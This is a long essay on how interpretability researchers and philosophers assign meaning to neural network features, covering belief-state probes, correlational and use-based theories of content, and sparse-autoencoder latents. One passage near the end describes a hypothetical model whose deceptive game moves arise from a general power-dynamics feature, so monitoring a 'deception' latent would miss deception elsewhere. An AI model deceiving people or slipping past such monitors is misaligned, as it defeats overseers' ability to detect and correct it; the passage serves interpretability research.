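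Later papers have filled some of these gaps. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer arrives at the Mess3 beliefs. Bayes' rule processes tokens in order, but attention processes them in parallel. Attention starts from the long-run average and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with less weight on more distant ones. This produces the wrong fractal, which the small network after attention corrects.

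In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested how changing the beliefs encoded in a network's activations affects its predictions. They used sequences generated by two simulated agents responding to one another, and a linear probe recovered the correct beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from another sequence. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to what they should have been under the new belief. This method did not work for every process they tried.

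All of these networks were trained on the process they were tested on. Balcells and colleagues instead gave six open language models long strings made up of two or three different letters, generated by 40 hidden processes. After 15,000 letters, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, and replacing the belief state with an unrelated one made predictions much worse. The researchers had selected processes that the models predicted well, so the result doesn't show how often language models represent belief states in this way.

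The evidence for ordinary prose is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) pushed a language model's activations along one of eight directions while it wrote text, moving the choice of direction step by step around a ring. A probe on the activations of a new transformer trained on this text recovered the ideal belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. On the same documents, the R² was 0.41 for a network trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere. Most of the fit therefore seems to come from traces of the direction in recent words, and much less from what the network learned about how the direction moves.

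In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B, an open model trained on natural text with no planted structure, and found 13 groups of latents whose combined activity roughly formed a triangle or tetrahedron. In five of these groups, position within the shape predicted upcoming tokens better than the best single latent did. Interventions further supported only one of the five, which seemed to concern grammatical person, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary. It is not yet known whether belief states of this kind account for many of the features in a large language model.

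### One text with two worlds, and one fact in two languages

Even a perfect predictor need not represent facts that make no difference to later text. Suppose the machine behind the two-state process has a lamp that turns red or green at random whenever the machine prints a 0, and the colour never affects what it prints. No context contains any information about the colour, so no account based on text could attribute a representation of it to the network. Now suppose the machine prints a slightly different zero when the lamp is green. The text then shows the colour, but the same continuations follow both zeros, so both kinds of context belong to state A and the causal states don't record the colour.

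Natural language seldom gives such clean cases, and it creates the opposite problem. Almost any detail in a passage may come up again, and someone may quote any sentence word for word, so hardly any two passages give exactly the same probabilities for every continuation. Taken literally, the definition puts nearly every passage in its own causal state. To get useful groups, researchers have to treat contexts as equivalent when their predictions are close enough, and they have to choose how close, just as they have to choose the threshold for an activation set.

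In some domains, grouping contexts by their continuations also groups them by the situation in the world. Shai and colleagues note that in tic-tac-toe, Othello and chess, the position on the board determines the probabilities of future moves. Different sequences of moves that lead to the same position therefore have the same probable continuations, so representing the board would help a model predict them.

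Translations show that a feature's content can't simply be a causal state. "It is snowing in Oslo" and "Il neige à Oslo" describe the same situation, but English usually follows the first and French the second, so they belong to very different causal states. Yet some latents respond to both a sentence and its translation, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent does.

A defender could say that a feature stands for one component of the prediction. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five independent processes, using a single number to encode each combination of their outputs. Nothing in the data marked the numbers as combinations. Representing beliefs about all five processes jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while representing beliefs about each process separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network used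 about ten, with a separate set of dimensions for each process. When the researchers made the processes slightly dependent on one another, networks still learned the separate representations first and added dimensions later.

Similarly, the word "neige" could combine "French" with "snow", and a network could save space by representing the language and the weather separately. With two languages and three kinds of weather, keeping separate beliefs rather than joint ones takes three dimensions instead of five. This could plausibly explain features that respond across languages, though the experiment used artificial processes and real languages don't match word for word. It also changes the account, because equivalence of continuations does not favour "snow in either language" over the other 61 groups that contain some but not all of the six combinations of language and weather. The account must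 also rely on language and weather varying more or less independently in the text, which does favour that group.

### Whether form is enough for meaning

Some people hold that a network's features would have no meaning even if they captured all the predictive structure of its training text. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the positions in this debate and treats Emily Bender and Alexander Koller as leading defenders of this view.

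Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, which is what speakers intend to communicate. A language model trains only on form, so it has no access to those intentions. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually answers in one person's place. This works for small talk. But when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a pair of sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

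Language models have read a great deal about bears and now answer questions like the one about the bear quite well, so the octopus's poor advice is weak evidence about these models. Bender and Koller's more basic argument doesn't depend on the advice being poor, because on their view even an octopus that gave excellent advice would have learned only relations among messages. Søgaard replies that this argument also needs the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which is an empirical claim and might be false. He adds that language models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they have to model it in some way to predict it, and what they learn might include semantics.

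Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill responded in 2022 by rejecting the assumption that meaning requires a link to things outside language. Many meaningful words refer to nothing we can point to. They argue that meaning can come from *conceptual role*, the way a concept relates to other concepts. To grasp "car" is partly to know that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle and that cars need roads, and text contains a lot of information about such relations. A feature would then get its content from its relations to other features, which is a richer basis than a set of contexts. Søgaard doubts that this view differs from Bender and Koller's as much as it seems to, because they could accept that models learn these relations but decline to call them meaning.

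Søgaard thinks that models have more than conceptual roles. Researchers have extracted a working bilingual dictionary by matching the word vectors of two languages using only their geometry. He argues that this would be impossible if the vectors captured only relations within each language. That doesn't seem to follow. If English and French speakers talk about similar things in similar ways, the relations among "snow", "cold" and "winter" will resemble those among their French counterparts, and this resemblance alone could explain the match. The resulting dictionary pairs "snow" with "neige", which is also a word. Søgaard partly allows for this by calling the result *weak* referential semantics, which links words to some other representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

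*Inferentialism*, a view associated with the philosopher Robert Brandom, also starts from relations among sentences, but it treats them as norms. Knowing what a sentence means requires knowing what would entitle someone to assert it and what else asserting it would commit them to. Arai and Tsugawa argue that this theory suits language models better than the distributional account, which they consider insufficient to explain how the models behave. Inferentialism also avoids the question of whether a model has intentions, since the norms belong to a linguistic community rather than a private mind.

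The norms of inference can conflict with the probabilities of text. After "The coin has come up heads five times, so the next toss will probably be", casual writing may well continue with "tails". A model that predicts "tails" matches those probabilities but makes a bad inference. Under inferentialism, a feature that led the model to "tails" would therefore be mistaken even if it grouped contexts perfectly. The causal-state account does not allow for this kind of mistake. Arai and Tsugawa base the norms partly on the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, and they propose a consensus theory of truth for such systems. But on that theory, a feature that represents a horse in the field is correct if everyone agrees that a horse is there, even if the animal is a cow.

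## Correlation between features and the world, and the problem of error

For a horse feature to be wrong because the animal in the field is a cow, whatever people agree about the animal, the feature's content must depend on what is in the field. The most obvious link between the feature and what is in the field is correlation. According to the *correlational account*, a feature represents what it carries information about. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed the best-known early version of this account.

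### Dretske's definition of information

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, treats information as something that exists whether or not anyone reads it. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in the woods because the tracks depend on the animals in a lawful way. His definition is

r carries the information that s is F if P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

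Here r is a signal and k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading makes this certain.

Dretske requires certainty partly because a lower threshold would cause problems when information is combined or passed along. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that a shape is red and 0.91 probable that it is square without carrying the information that it is a red square, because the probability of both together might be below 0.9. The same threshold would also violate what Dretske calls the *xerox principle*: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With two links of 0.91 each, the probability across the whole chain can fall to about 0.83, which is below the threshold.

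Because the definition requires lawful dependence, it can distinguish some properties that have the same activation set. If every sphere a system meets happens to be plastic, the system's state may depend on their shape but not on their material, and it then carries information only about shape. The definition still can't distinguish having three sides from having three angles.

The definition also makes false information impossible. A state can carry the information that a horse is present only if a horse is present, and no state can carry information about Santa Claus. Dretske therefore needs a further step, based on learning, to explain how a state can represent something false.

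Dretske's definition of information requires certainty, and few signals in a neural network meet that standard. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that successful probes are good evidence that a language model's activations carry information about the world. Their main example is a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the contents of each square from the network with an error rate of 1.7%. By Dretske's definition, a reading with a 1.7% chance of being wrong carries no information about the square. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes considered the requirement of certainty a mistake, and later correlational accounts mostly drop it.

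### The disjunction problem in numbers

If a feature can be active when its supposed content is absent, the disjunction problem arises again. Fodor (1984) named the problem in *Semantics, Wisconsin style* and raised it against causal theories of content. The simplest of these holds that a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. *Covariance II* points out that this theory runs into trouble because some things that aren't cats cause the "cat" symbol and some cats don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, there is still no agreed way to separate the causes that determine a symbol's content from the others.

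In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Wentworth worried that researchers who rely on correlations would mistake a horse feature that sometimes makes errors for one with mixed meanings. This could happen, for example, in a hypothetical collection of 10,000 images, where 1,000 show horses, 200 show cows at night and 8,800 show neither. The horse feature is active on 95% of the horses, 60% of the cows at night and 0.5% of the rest, which gives 950 + 120 + 44 = 1,114 activations. As a detector of horses, the feature has a precision of 950/1,114 = 0.85 and a recall of 0.95, so its F1 score is 0.90. As a detector of "horse or cow at night", it has a precision of 0.96, a recall of 0.89 and an F1 score of 0.92. A researcher who chose between the labels by F1 score would therefore choose "horse or cow at night".

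*Mutual information* gives the same result. It measures how much learning whether a state S obtains reduces uncertainty about whether the feature F is active:

I(S; F) = H(F) − H(F | S)

The uncertainty about F, written H(F), is 0.504 bits before anyone looks at the image. Learning whether the image shows a horse reduces this to 0.147 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.36 bits. Learning whether it shows a horse or a cow at night reduces the uncertainty to 0.099 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.40 bits. If a feature represents whatever it shares the most information with, this one represents "horse or cow at night", and its activations on the 120 cows are correct.

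Under this rule, the 44 activations on other images still count as errors. If the feature were active on only 30% of the cows at night, the rule would narrowly select "horse", and its activations on those cows would count as errors too. The rule therefore allows for a feature that occasionally confuses cows with horses, but not for one that does so most of the time.

A weaker account requires only positive correlation. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, note that misrepresentation is then obviously possible, because two things can be positively correlated even though one sometimes occurs without the other. They are right, but the feature in the example is positively correlated with horses, with cows at night, and with the category that includes both. Its activation on a cow at night would be wrong if it represented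 horses, but right if it represented cows at night or the combined category.

A feature's content may sometimes really be disjunctive. One reader of the dialogue doubts that training pushes any single component to respond only to horses. A network could recognise horses perfectly by checking that two features are both active, one representing "horse or cow at night" and the other "horse or submarine". A truly mixed feature and a fallible horse feature can have the same statistics, which is a problem for the correlational account.

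### Usher's statistical account

Marius Usher, a psychologist, tries to solve the problem by changing which probabilities are compared. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), he proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, express this as two conditions for a representation Rᵢ to represent a state Sᵢ:

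P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) for every other state Sⱼ

P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ) for every other representation Rⱼ

The first condition is that the state makes this feature more likely to be active than any other state does. The second is that no other feature is a better sign of that state. Both come from pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure used to show how strongly "coffee" goes with "cup". Ordinary mutual information instead averages over every combination, including images without horses on which the feature is inactive.

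"Horse" scores higher on the first condition than "horse or cow at night", because the feature is active on 95% of horses but only 89% of the combined group. The cows at night therefore count as errors, as we wanted. This holds even when errors are common. If cows at night made up 20% of all images and horses still made up 10%, the feature would be active on more cows than horses, but "horse" would still score higher. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics*, gives the example of a vulnerable animal that raises many false alarms about danger. He sees such errors as a normal result of categorising things with a noisy brain, and not necessarily as a malfunction.

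The same condition favours contents that are too narrow. Suppose 80% of the horse pictures are well lit, and the feature is active on 99% of those and 79% of the others, so the overall rate is still 95%.

| Candidate content | Chance that the feature is active, given the content | Chance of the content, given that the feature is active | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or cow at night | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
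| Horse | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Horse in good light | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

The first condition now selects "horse in good light" as the feature's content, so when the feature is active on a real horse at dusk, it misrepresents the horse as well lit. Restricting the content further, to well-lit horses seen from the side, might raise the probability again. The second condition can't make "horse" the content instead. If the network has another feature that is a better sign of well-lit horses, "horse in good light" fails the second condition while "horse" still fails the first, so the feature represents neither.

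Robert Rupert's *best test theory* avoids this by limiting the candidates to natural kinds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the theory compares how often each kind of thing an organism meets triggers a given mental symbol, and chooses the kind with the highest rate. Horses plausibly form a natural kind, while horses in good light and horses-or-cows-at-night do not. But many of the features researchers report are for things like idioms, bridges and programming errors, which are not natural kinds. The theory also has trouble with language, since a child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig, and a language model with a pig feature never encounters pigs.

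Artiga and Sebastián object that some representations respond more reliably to something other than what they represent. The dronefly is a harmless insect that resembles a honeybee, and predators avoid both. If a predator's "bee" state responded slightly more reliably to droneflies than to bees, Usher's first condition would imply that it represents droneflies, which would make it hard to explain why the predator doesn't eat them. They also object that the account depends too heavily on how common bees and droneflies are. That objection doesn't seem to apply to the first condition, which compares the response to each insect separately, but the case where droneflies trigger the response more reliably is still a counterexample.

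They also point out that the second condition allows only one representation for each content, although brains often represent the same thing twice, for example through sight and hearing. Networks probably do too. Templeton and colleagues found eleven "San Francisco" latents in their largest autoencoder, and on Usher's account at most one of them could represent San Francisco.

### Text between the feature and the world

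Even if correlation could separate horses from cows, a feature might correlate better with something nearer than the horse, which in a brain could be the image on the retina or activity in an earlier visual area. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of a face-selective region whose activity depends on cells in the thalamus and may correlate with them at least as closely as with faces. They call this the problem of *wrong distality*, meaning that the account places the content at the wrong distance from the representation.

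In language models, one can state the problem exactly. Events in the world influence what people write, and the text in turn determines the network's activations:

world → text → feature

One can break down the information that the world and the text together carry about the feature in two ways:

I(text; feature) + I(world; feature | text) = I(world; feature) + I(text; feature | world)

Once the text and the network are fixed, the world makes no further difference to the activation, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative. Therefore

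I(world; feature) ≤ I(text; feature)

Suppose a horse is in a field on half of all days, a daily report is right about whether it is there 90% of the time, and a feature is active exactly when the report mentions a horse. The feature then has 1 bit of mutual information with the report and about 0.53 bits with the horse's presence in the field. If a feature represents whatever it correlates with best, this one represents whether the report mentions a horse, so it makes no mistake on days when the report is wrong.

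A trained network normally has no randomness between input and activation, so the text determines whether a feature is active. The feature's best possible correlate is therefore the property of being a text that activates it, which only redescribes the activation set. If the feature represented that property, it could never be in error.

The inequality applies to the whole text, and a simple property of the text can correlate with a feature less well than the world does. If people report that a horse is in the field in ten different phrasings and the feature responds to all of them, the horse's presence may correlate with the feature better than any one phrase does. This partly defends the correlational account, provided the account excludes artificial properties such as being one of the texts that activate the feature. But "the text says that a horse is in the field" isn't an artificial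 property, and in this example it correlates perfectly with the feature.

The xerox principle doesn't determine what a feature represents either. Dretske's definition implies that if a doorbell's sound carries the information that the bell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries both pieces of information. A feature could likewise carry information about both a text and a horse, whichever one it represents. The philosopher Chris Eliasmith proposed excluding from the candidates for what is represented anything that the system's own computation links to the representation. This would rule out activations in earlier layers, but Artiga and Sebastián reply that it doesn't rule out intermediaries outside the system, such as light or things that merely look like faces. For a language model, the printed text is such an intermediary.

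### What the feature indicated during training

Dretske explains error by saying that a state's content is the information it came to carry through learning. After learning, the state can occur when what it represents is absent, which results in a false belief. For example, a student who learned to recognise dogs in good conditions, with a teacher who corrected mistakes, may later mistake a fox for a dog.

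Fodor objected that no principled line separates learning from having learned. This is less of a problem for a neural network, because developers stop adjusting its parameters at a definite time. But a language model is usually trained in several stages, first to predict text and then, in many cases, to give answers that people rate highly. A feature might carry different information at the end of each stage.

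A similar ambiguity arises in animals. Usher cites an experiment in which monkeys learned to tell cats from dogs and then learned a new task. Some cells that had responded to cats came to respond to animals with long legs. Usher argues that if a cell's history determines what it represents, these cells should probably still represent cats, but their present correlations suggest that they represent long-legged animals.

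Fodor's other objection is stronger. If the student had met the fox just before the end of training, the fox would have triggered the same state, so the state was already as much a sign of "dog or fox" as of "dog". The same objection applies to the horse feature. If the training images had the same mix as the 10,000 above, only 85% of the feature's activations during training were on horses. If the training set had contained no cows at night, the figure would have been 950/994, or about 96%. Even if the feature had responded only to horses throughout training, it would still have been disposed to respond to cows at night.

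One could reply that the teacher meant the student to learn "dog". An image classifier's training labels do provide such a standard, because someone marked the dim picture "cow". But this standard, like the fuel gauge's, comes from people and not from the network. A language model in its first stage of training has no such labels, since the only correct answer is the token that comes next. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, sees a persistent tension in accounts like Dretske's between giving states definite contents and allowing misrepresentation. Some philosophers try to resolve this tension by basing the standard on what learning selected a state to do.

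Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects to the learning step because a state can acquire the role of indicating something only if the system is already organised to use its states in this way. That organisation is part of what the theory was supposed to explain.

### Mistakes that depend on correct responses

Fodor's own solution, *asymmetric dependence*, begins with the idea that mistakes depend on correct responses. Cows trigger the "horse" symbol only because they look like horses and horses trigger it. Horses would still trigger it even if no one ever confused them with cows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a symbol represents Xs on this theory if

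1. it is a law that Xs cause the symbol;
2. anything else that causes the symbol does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, rather than as a matter of history.

The second condition gives the desired answer for the cow at night. It doesn't depend on how often the system is right, so it would also apply to a system that had made more mistakes than correct identifications.

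Testing the theory on a network would require breaking the connection between horses and the feature, then checking whether cows still activate it. Removing horse pictures from the training set wouldn't work, because that changes the feature's history, which the third condition excludes. A researcher could instead edit the trained network, but the result would depend on the edit. Disabling a detector for four-legged outlines might stop the feature from responding to both horses and cows, while disabling a detector for manes might stop it from responding to many horses but not to cows in dim light, which activate it by their outline alone. The theory doesn't specify which edit counts as breaking the law that horses cause the symbol.

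Interventions also seem to violate the second condition. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that an electrode could trigger almost any brain state, regardless of what usually causes it. Researchers routinely do the equivalent to networks. When Templeton and colleagues turned up the Golden Gate Bridge latent, its activity didn't depend on the bridge's ability to activate it. If such causes count, hardly any feature satisfies the theory. It seems reasonable to exclude them because they bypass the feature's normal inputs, but then the theory needs an account of which inputs are normal.

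The distance problem arises here too. In a simplified case, horses activate a feature only through one kind of outline. If the outline stopped activating the feature, horses would stop activating it too. But if horses changed their appearance, the outline would still activate the feature even though horses no longer did. The horses' effect on the feature therefore depends on the outline's effect, but not vice versa, so the theory makes the outline the content. By the same reasoning, if horses activate a language model's feature only through a sentence about a horse, the feature represents the sentence. When many outlines or sentences can activate the feature, no single one is fundamental, and the theory may assign no content at all.

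### Error as failed prediction

The reader who replied to Wentworth and Petersen would count the horse feature's response to the dimly lit cow as an error only if it led to bad predictions. Wentworth appears to favour a related view, that a belief's content is what it implies about future observations, and says he and Petersen sometimes argue about it.

This idea is easier to apply to a network than to a brain, because a network's outputs have a fixed interpretation. A network that cleans up pictures predicts pixels, and a language model predicts tokens. Researchers could also test whether a feature caused a bad prediction. If suppressing the horse feature made the cleaned-up picture more like the real cow, the feature's activation presumably caused the error. But suppressing an accurate feature might also improve a prediction by luck.

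It is harder to decide how confident a prediction must be before the feature counts as wrong. When the horse feature is active, there is an 85% chance of a horse, an 11% chance of a cow at night and a 4% chance of something else. A network that predicted these odds would be as accurate as the feature allows, even though it would give a cow only an 11% chance when the animal was a cow. It would be odd to call that a misrepresentation, and "probably a horse, perhaps a cow" might describe the feature better. A network that predicted a horse with 99% confidence would be wrong 15% of the time, rather than the 1% its confidence implies. There is no obvious point between 85% and 99% confidence at which the feature's content changes from "horse or cow at night" to "horse".

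Failed prediction is the wrong standard of error for a language model's features if their content is supposed to concern the world. Suppose a reporter mistakes a cow in a field for a horse, then writes that the owner led the horse home. A horse feature that was active from the first sentence of the story would help the model predict the rest, so the activation would count as correct even though no horse was there. If the story instead ended with a correction, the same activation could lead to a bad prediction and count as an error, although the animal in the field was the same.

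## What the rest of the network does with a feature

Before a network outputs a token or pixel, its later layers can use a feature's activation in their own computations. They may respond to a "horse" feature by filling in a mane, or the feature may have no effect on them. Many philosophers and interpretability researchers look to this later processing to determine what a feature represents.

### Information that nothing uses

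Suppose a layer has only two activations, h₁ and h₂. h₁ is 1 if the subject of the sentence is plural and 0 otherwise, and h₂ is 1 if the text uses British spelling and 0 otherwise. If everything after this layer depends only on 2h₁ + 0h₂, a probe on h₂ detects British spelling perfectly, but changing h₂ has no effect on the output. Real networks can easily carry unused information like this, because whatever is added to the running total of activations stays there unless a later update cancels it.

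In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) report a similar case in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. More latents distinguished plural nouns from singular ones than affected the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The latents that didn't affect this choice may do something else, so the result shows only that the model doesn't use them to choose verbs.

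Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels of representation. At the lowest, any state that covaries with something counts as a representation of it. At the next level, a state must carry information relevant to the system's goals, in a format that later parts of the system could use. The signal leaving the retina contains enough information to identify an object, but no simple readout can extract it. The texture of a maze's walls might be easy to read from a rat's brain but useless to the rat as it looks for food. At the highest level, the state must affect what the system does. Activity in a face-selective region of the brain meets this standard, because stimulating the region makes people see face-like images and damaging it impairs their recognition of faces. Baker and colleagues don't treat the higher levels as more correct, since each level suits different research questions.

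A probe, usually linear, tests only for the middle level. It also depends on the researcher's assumptions about which information matters and what later layers can read.

### Harding's criteria and Yetman's map

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for representation in language models, which Yetman (2025) sets out in *Representation in large language models*. A pattern of activations represents a property Z in a given task if it meets all three:

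1. **Information:** the pattern carries information about Z.
2. **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z on some input.

The British-spelling activation meets the information criterion but not the use criterion. The misrepresentation criterion excludes contents such as "being an input that activates this feature", because every activation would be correct.

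Yetman keeps the information criterion and divides use into several conditions. The system must be able to exploit the information about Z, doing so must enable behaviour related to Z that survives small changes in circumstances, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. A paper map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates by it, but not when they use it to soak up milk. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing its owner does relates to ink. Yetman also drops Harding's restriction to a single task, because having the map helps explain how a person gets from any point in the city to any other, and an account of what the map represents should reflect that.

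Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but accuracy alone explains neither. Someone who lines up an accurate map with south at the top will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will arrive even if the map shows every other street in the wrong place. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state and can't be false.

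These examples show that a system's success depends on how it uses a representation as well as on the representation's accuracy. But Harding's criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and the highway driver's map misrepresents most of Toronto, which it could not do without a standard of correctness. Knowledge is also a weak counterexample, since on most accounts it is a true belief that could have been false.

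Without the criterion, the disjunction problem returns. Suppose the picture-cleaning network reliably draws a mane whenever its "horse" feature is active, including when the picture shows a cow at night. Yetman allows robust failure to count as robust behaviour, so the feature seems to meet the conditions for representing both *horse* and *horse or cow at night*. Yetman doesn't claim to settle such questions, and stays neutral on whether language models represent the world or only text.

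### Reading content from effects

The most direct way to infer what a feature represents from its effects is to intervene on it, for example by turning up the Golden Gate Bridge latent, but the size of the change matters. Solinsky and Pakhomov first ranked latents by the calculated effect of a tiny change, which takes much less computation than running the model with a large one. On one set of sentences, this search found only one of three latents for plural nouns, although the other two had strong effects when the researchers changed them by a realistic amount.

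Some effects are readable from the network's weights. A language model's final step multiplies its last vector by a matrix W_U, which has one column for each token, to give every token a score. The higher the score, the more probable the token. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction d by the same matrix gives

scores = norm(d) W_U

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before this step. The tokens with the highest scores are those that the latent promotes most directly. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, used these tokens to improve the labels that a language model writes for latents. The Pythia latent that promotes "her" and "she" is a case where a label based on inputs alone had failed.

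Liu and Deng (2026) use the weights as their main evidence in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* In layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, one latent promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Another promotes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust", so it is unlikely to represent that someone is trustworthy. A third promotes "Ex", "EX" and "exh", which suggests that it represents a string of letters.

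Liu and Deng also compare a latent's encoder with the vectors of the input tokens, to find which tokens activate it, and its decoder with the weights of the next attention layer. Attention matches a *query* from one position in the text with a *key* from another, and more information passes between the positions when the match is better. A latent can therefore affect where a position gets information from, or how much other positions get from it, without promoting any recognisable group of words.

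Liu and Deng classed a latent as semantic if the ten tokens it promoted most had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models met these criteria. This share depends heavily on the cut-offs, which they set at the median values for one layer. The spelling requirement also makes a latent that promotes "espresso", "latte" and "mug" less likely to qualify, although those words share a subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last one. When they tested input tokens instead, the share was high in the early layers and negligible after the first third of the network.

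Liu and Deng checked these results by zeroing up to 100 semantic latents per layer, each on the text that activated it most. The score of the latent's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison latents. (A change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.2 if all other scores stay the same.) The median change in the attention pattern was at least 43 times as large for latents that the weights had linked to queries as for comparison latents. This is good evidence that the weights predict real effects, but only at each latent's highest activation, and most activations are weaker.

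### Plural nouns and plural verbs

Solinsky and Pakhomov define a feature's meaning by its place in a causal chain that runs from the prompt, through other features, to the model's output. They used pairs of sentences such as "The man that the dog sees…" and "The men that the dog sees…", where the next verb should agree with "man" or "men". For each sentence they calculated a score B, the model's preference for singular over plural verbs, based on 367 pairs of verb forms. They then gave a latent in the plural sentence the value it had in the singular one and measured

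strength = (B after the change − B for plural) / (B for singular − B for plural)

If B is 2 for the "man" sentence and −1 for the "men" sentence, and the change raises the second value to 0.6, the strength is 1.6/3 ≈ 0.53. The change has moved the model about halfway to treating the subject as singular.

Giving one plural-noun latent its singular value in plural sentences had an average strength of 0.53. The opposite change, giving the latent its plural value in singular sentences, had a strength of only 0.13. Solinsky and Pakhomov think the model marks nouns as plural and treats singular as the default. The main number latent in Gemma 2 2B had a similar asymmetry, but in Llama 3.1 8B the asymmetry was reversed. Solinsky and Pakhomov also searched the input vectors of all three models, and almost every relevant latent they found was for plurals.

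A latent that activates on the word "men" and one that activates at the end of the prompt can both make a plural verb more likely. Solinsky and Pakhomov call the first a "plural noun" feature and the second a "generate a plural verb" feature. The two differ in where they activate and what causes them to activate, but their effects on the verb would not distinguish them.

The researchers almost misread one latent by relying on its effects. When they set it high at the end of these prompts, it strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs. But when they left the model alone, the latent's strength varied with whether the noun inside the clause ("dog") was singular or plural, so the model was not using it to make the verb agree with the distant subject. Because an intervention can produce effects that a feature never has in normal operation, they concluded that they also had to check whether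 a latent's values clearly differ between contexts that call for its supposed function and contexts that do not.

Several plural-noun latents had nearly the same effect on verbs but were active on different nouns. One responded mainly to people ("children"), another to objects ("lamps"), and a third to religion and the arts ("saints", "songs"). If their content is their effect on verbs, all three mean *plural*. But they may well affect other words differently, so the content a researcher finds this way depends on which outputs he or she measures.

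### Features of the activations and features of the model

An autoencoder is trained on a different task from the network it analyses. Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, in Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, therefore distinguish *features of the activations* from *features of the model*. Features of the activations help to describe the statistical structure of a layer's activations, ideally in as few bits as possible. Features of the model are the ones its computations use. In the two-number layer, British spelling is a feature of the activations but not of the model. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that methods analysing each layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations.

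The post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives an imaginary example in which a language model's training text excludes Wikipedia, but researchers train an autoencoder on the model's activations using text that includes it. The autoencoder may well learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, because doing so helps it compress the activations. The model never encountered that style in training, so nothing would have led it to dedicate a direction to it.

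In the other example, a language model plays strategy games, and an autoencoder finds a latent that appears to represent strategic deception. But the model's deceptive moves come from a more general feature for power dynamics, and the ones in these games happen to cluster in one direction. Anyone who monitored the latent would miss deception that the general feature produced in other situations.

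There is also evidence that an autoencoder can find structure the network never learned to use. Heap and colleagues found well-labelled latents in networks with random parameters. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that autoencoders explained about as much of the variation in activations for an untrained Pythia model as for the trained one. Training apparently made the activations more useful for producing language without making them more regular.

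None of this shows that latents in trained networks are usually features of the activations only. A commenter defending *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* accepts that the post is not a knockdown argument, and Liu and Deng's results show that many latents have specific effects. But those effects don't prove that the network uses the latent as a unit. Suppose later layers use only the component of the activations along u = (1, 0), and a latent has the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). Removing one unit of d lowers that component by 0.6 because the two directions overlap. Similarly, the "strategic deception" latent could pass an intervention test because it overlaps with the feature for power dynamics.

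### Meaning as use

Lewis Smith argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, an idea he adapts from Wittgenstein. For example, in his work on how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, several latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. When he looked at the texts across the whole dataset that activated them most, many seemed to have a more specific role. Smith thinks they still just mark number within the relative-clause computation. On this view, the latent for "saints" and "songs" can mean *plural* when the model chooses a verb and something narrower in another computation.

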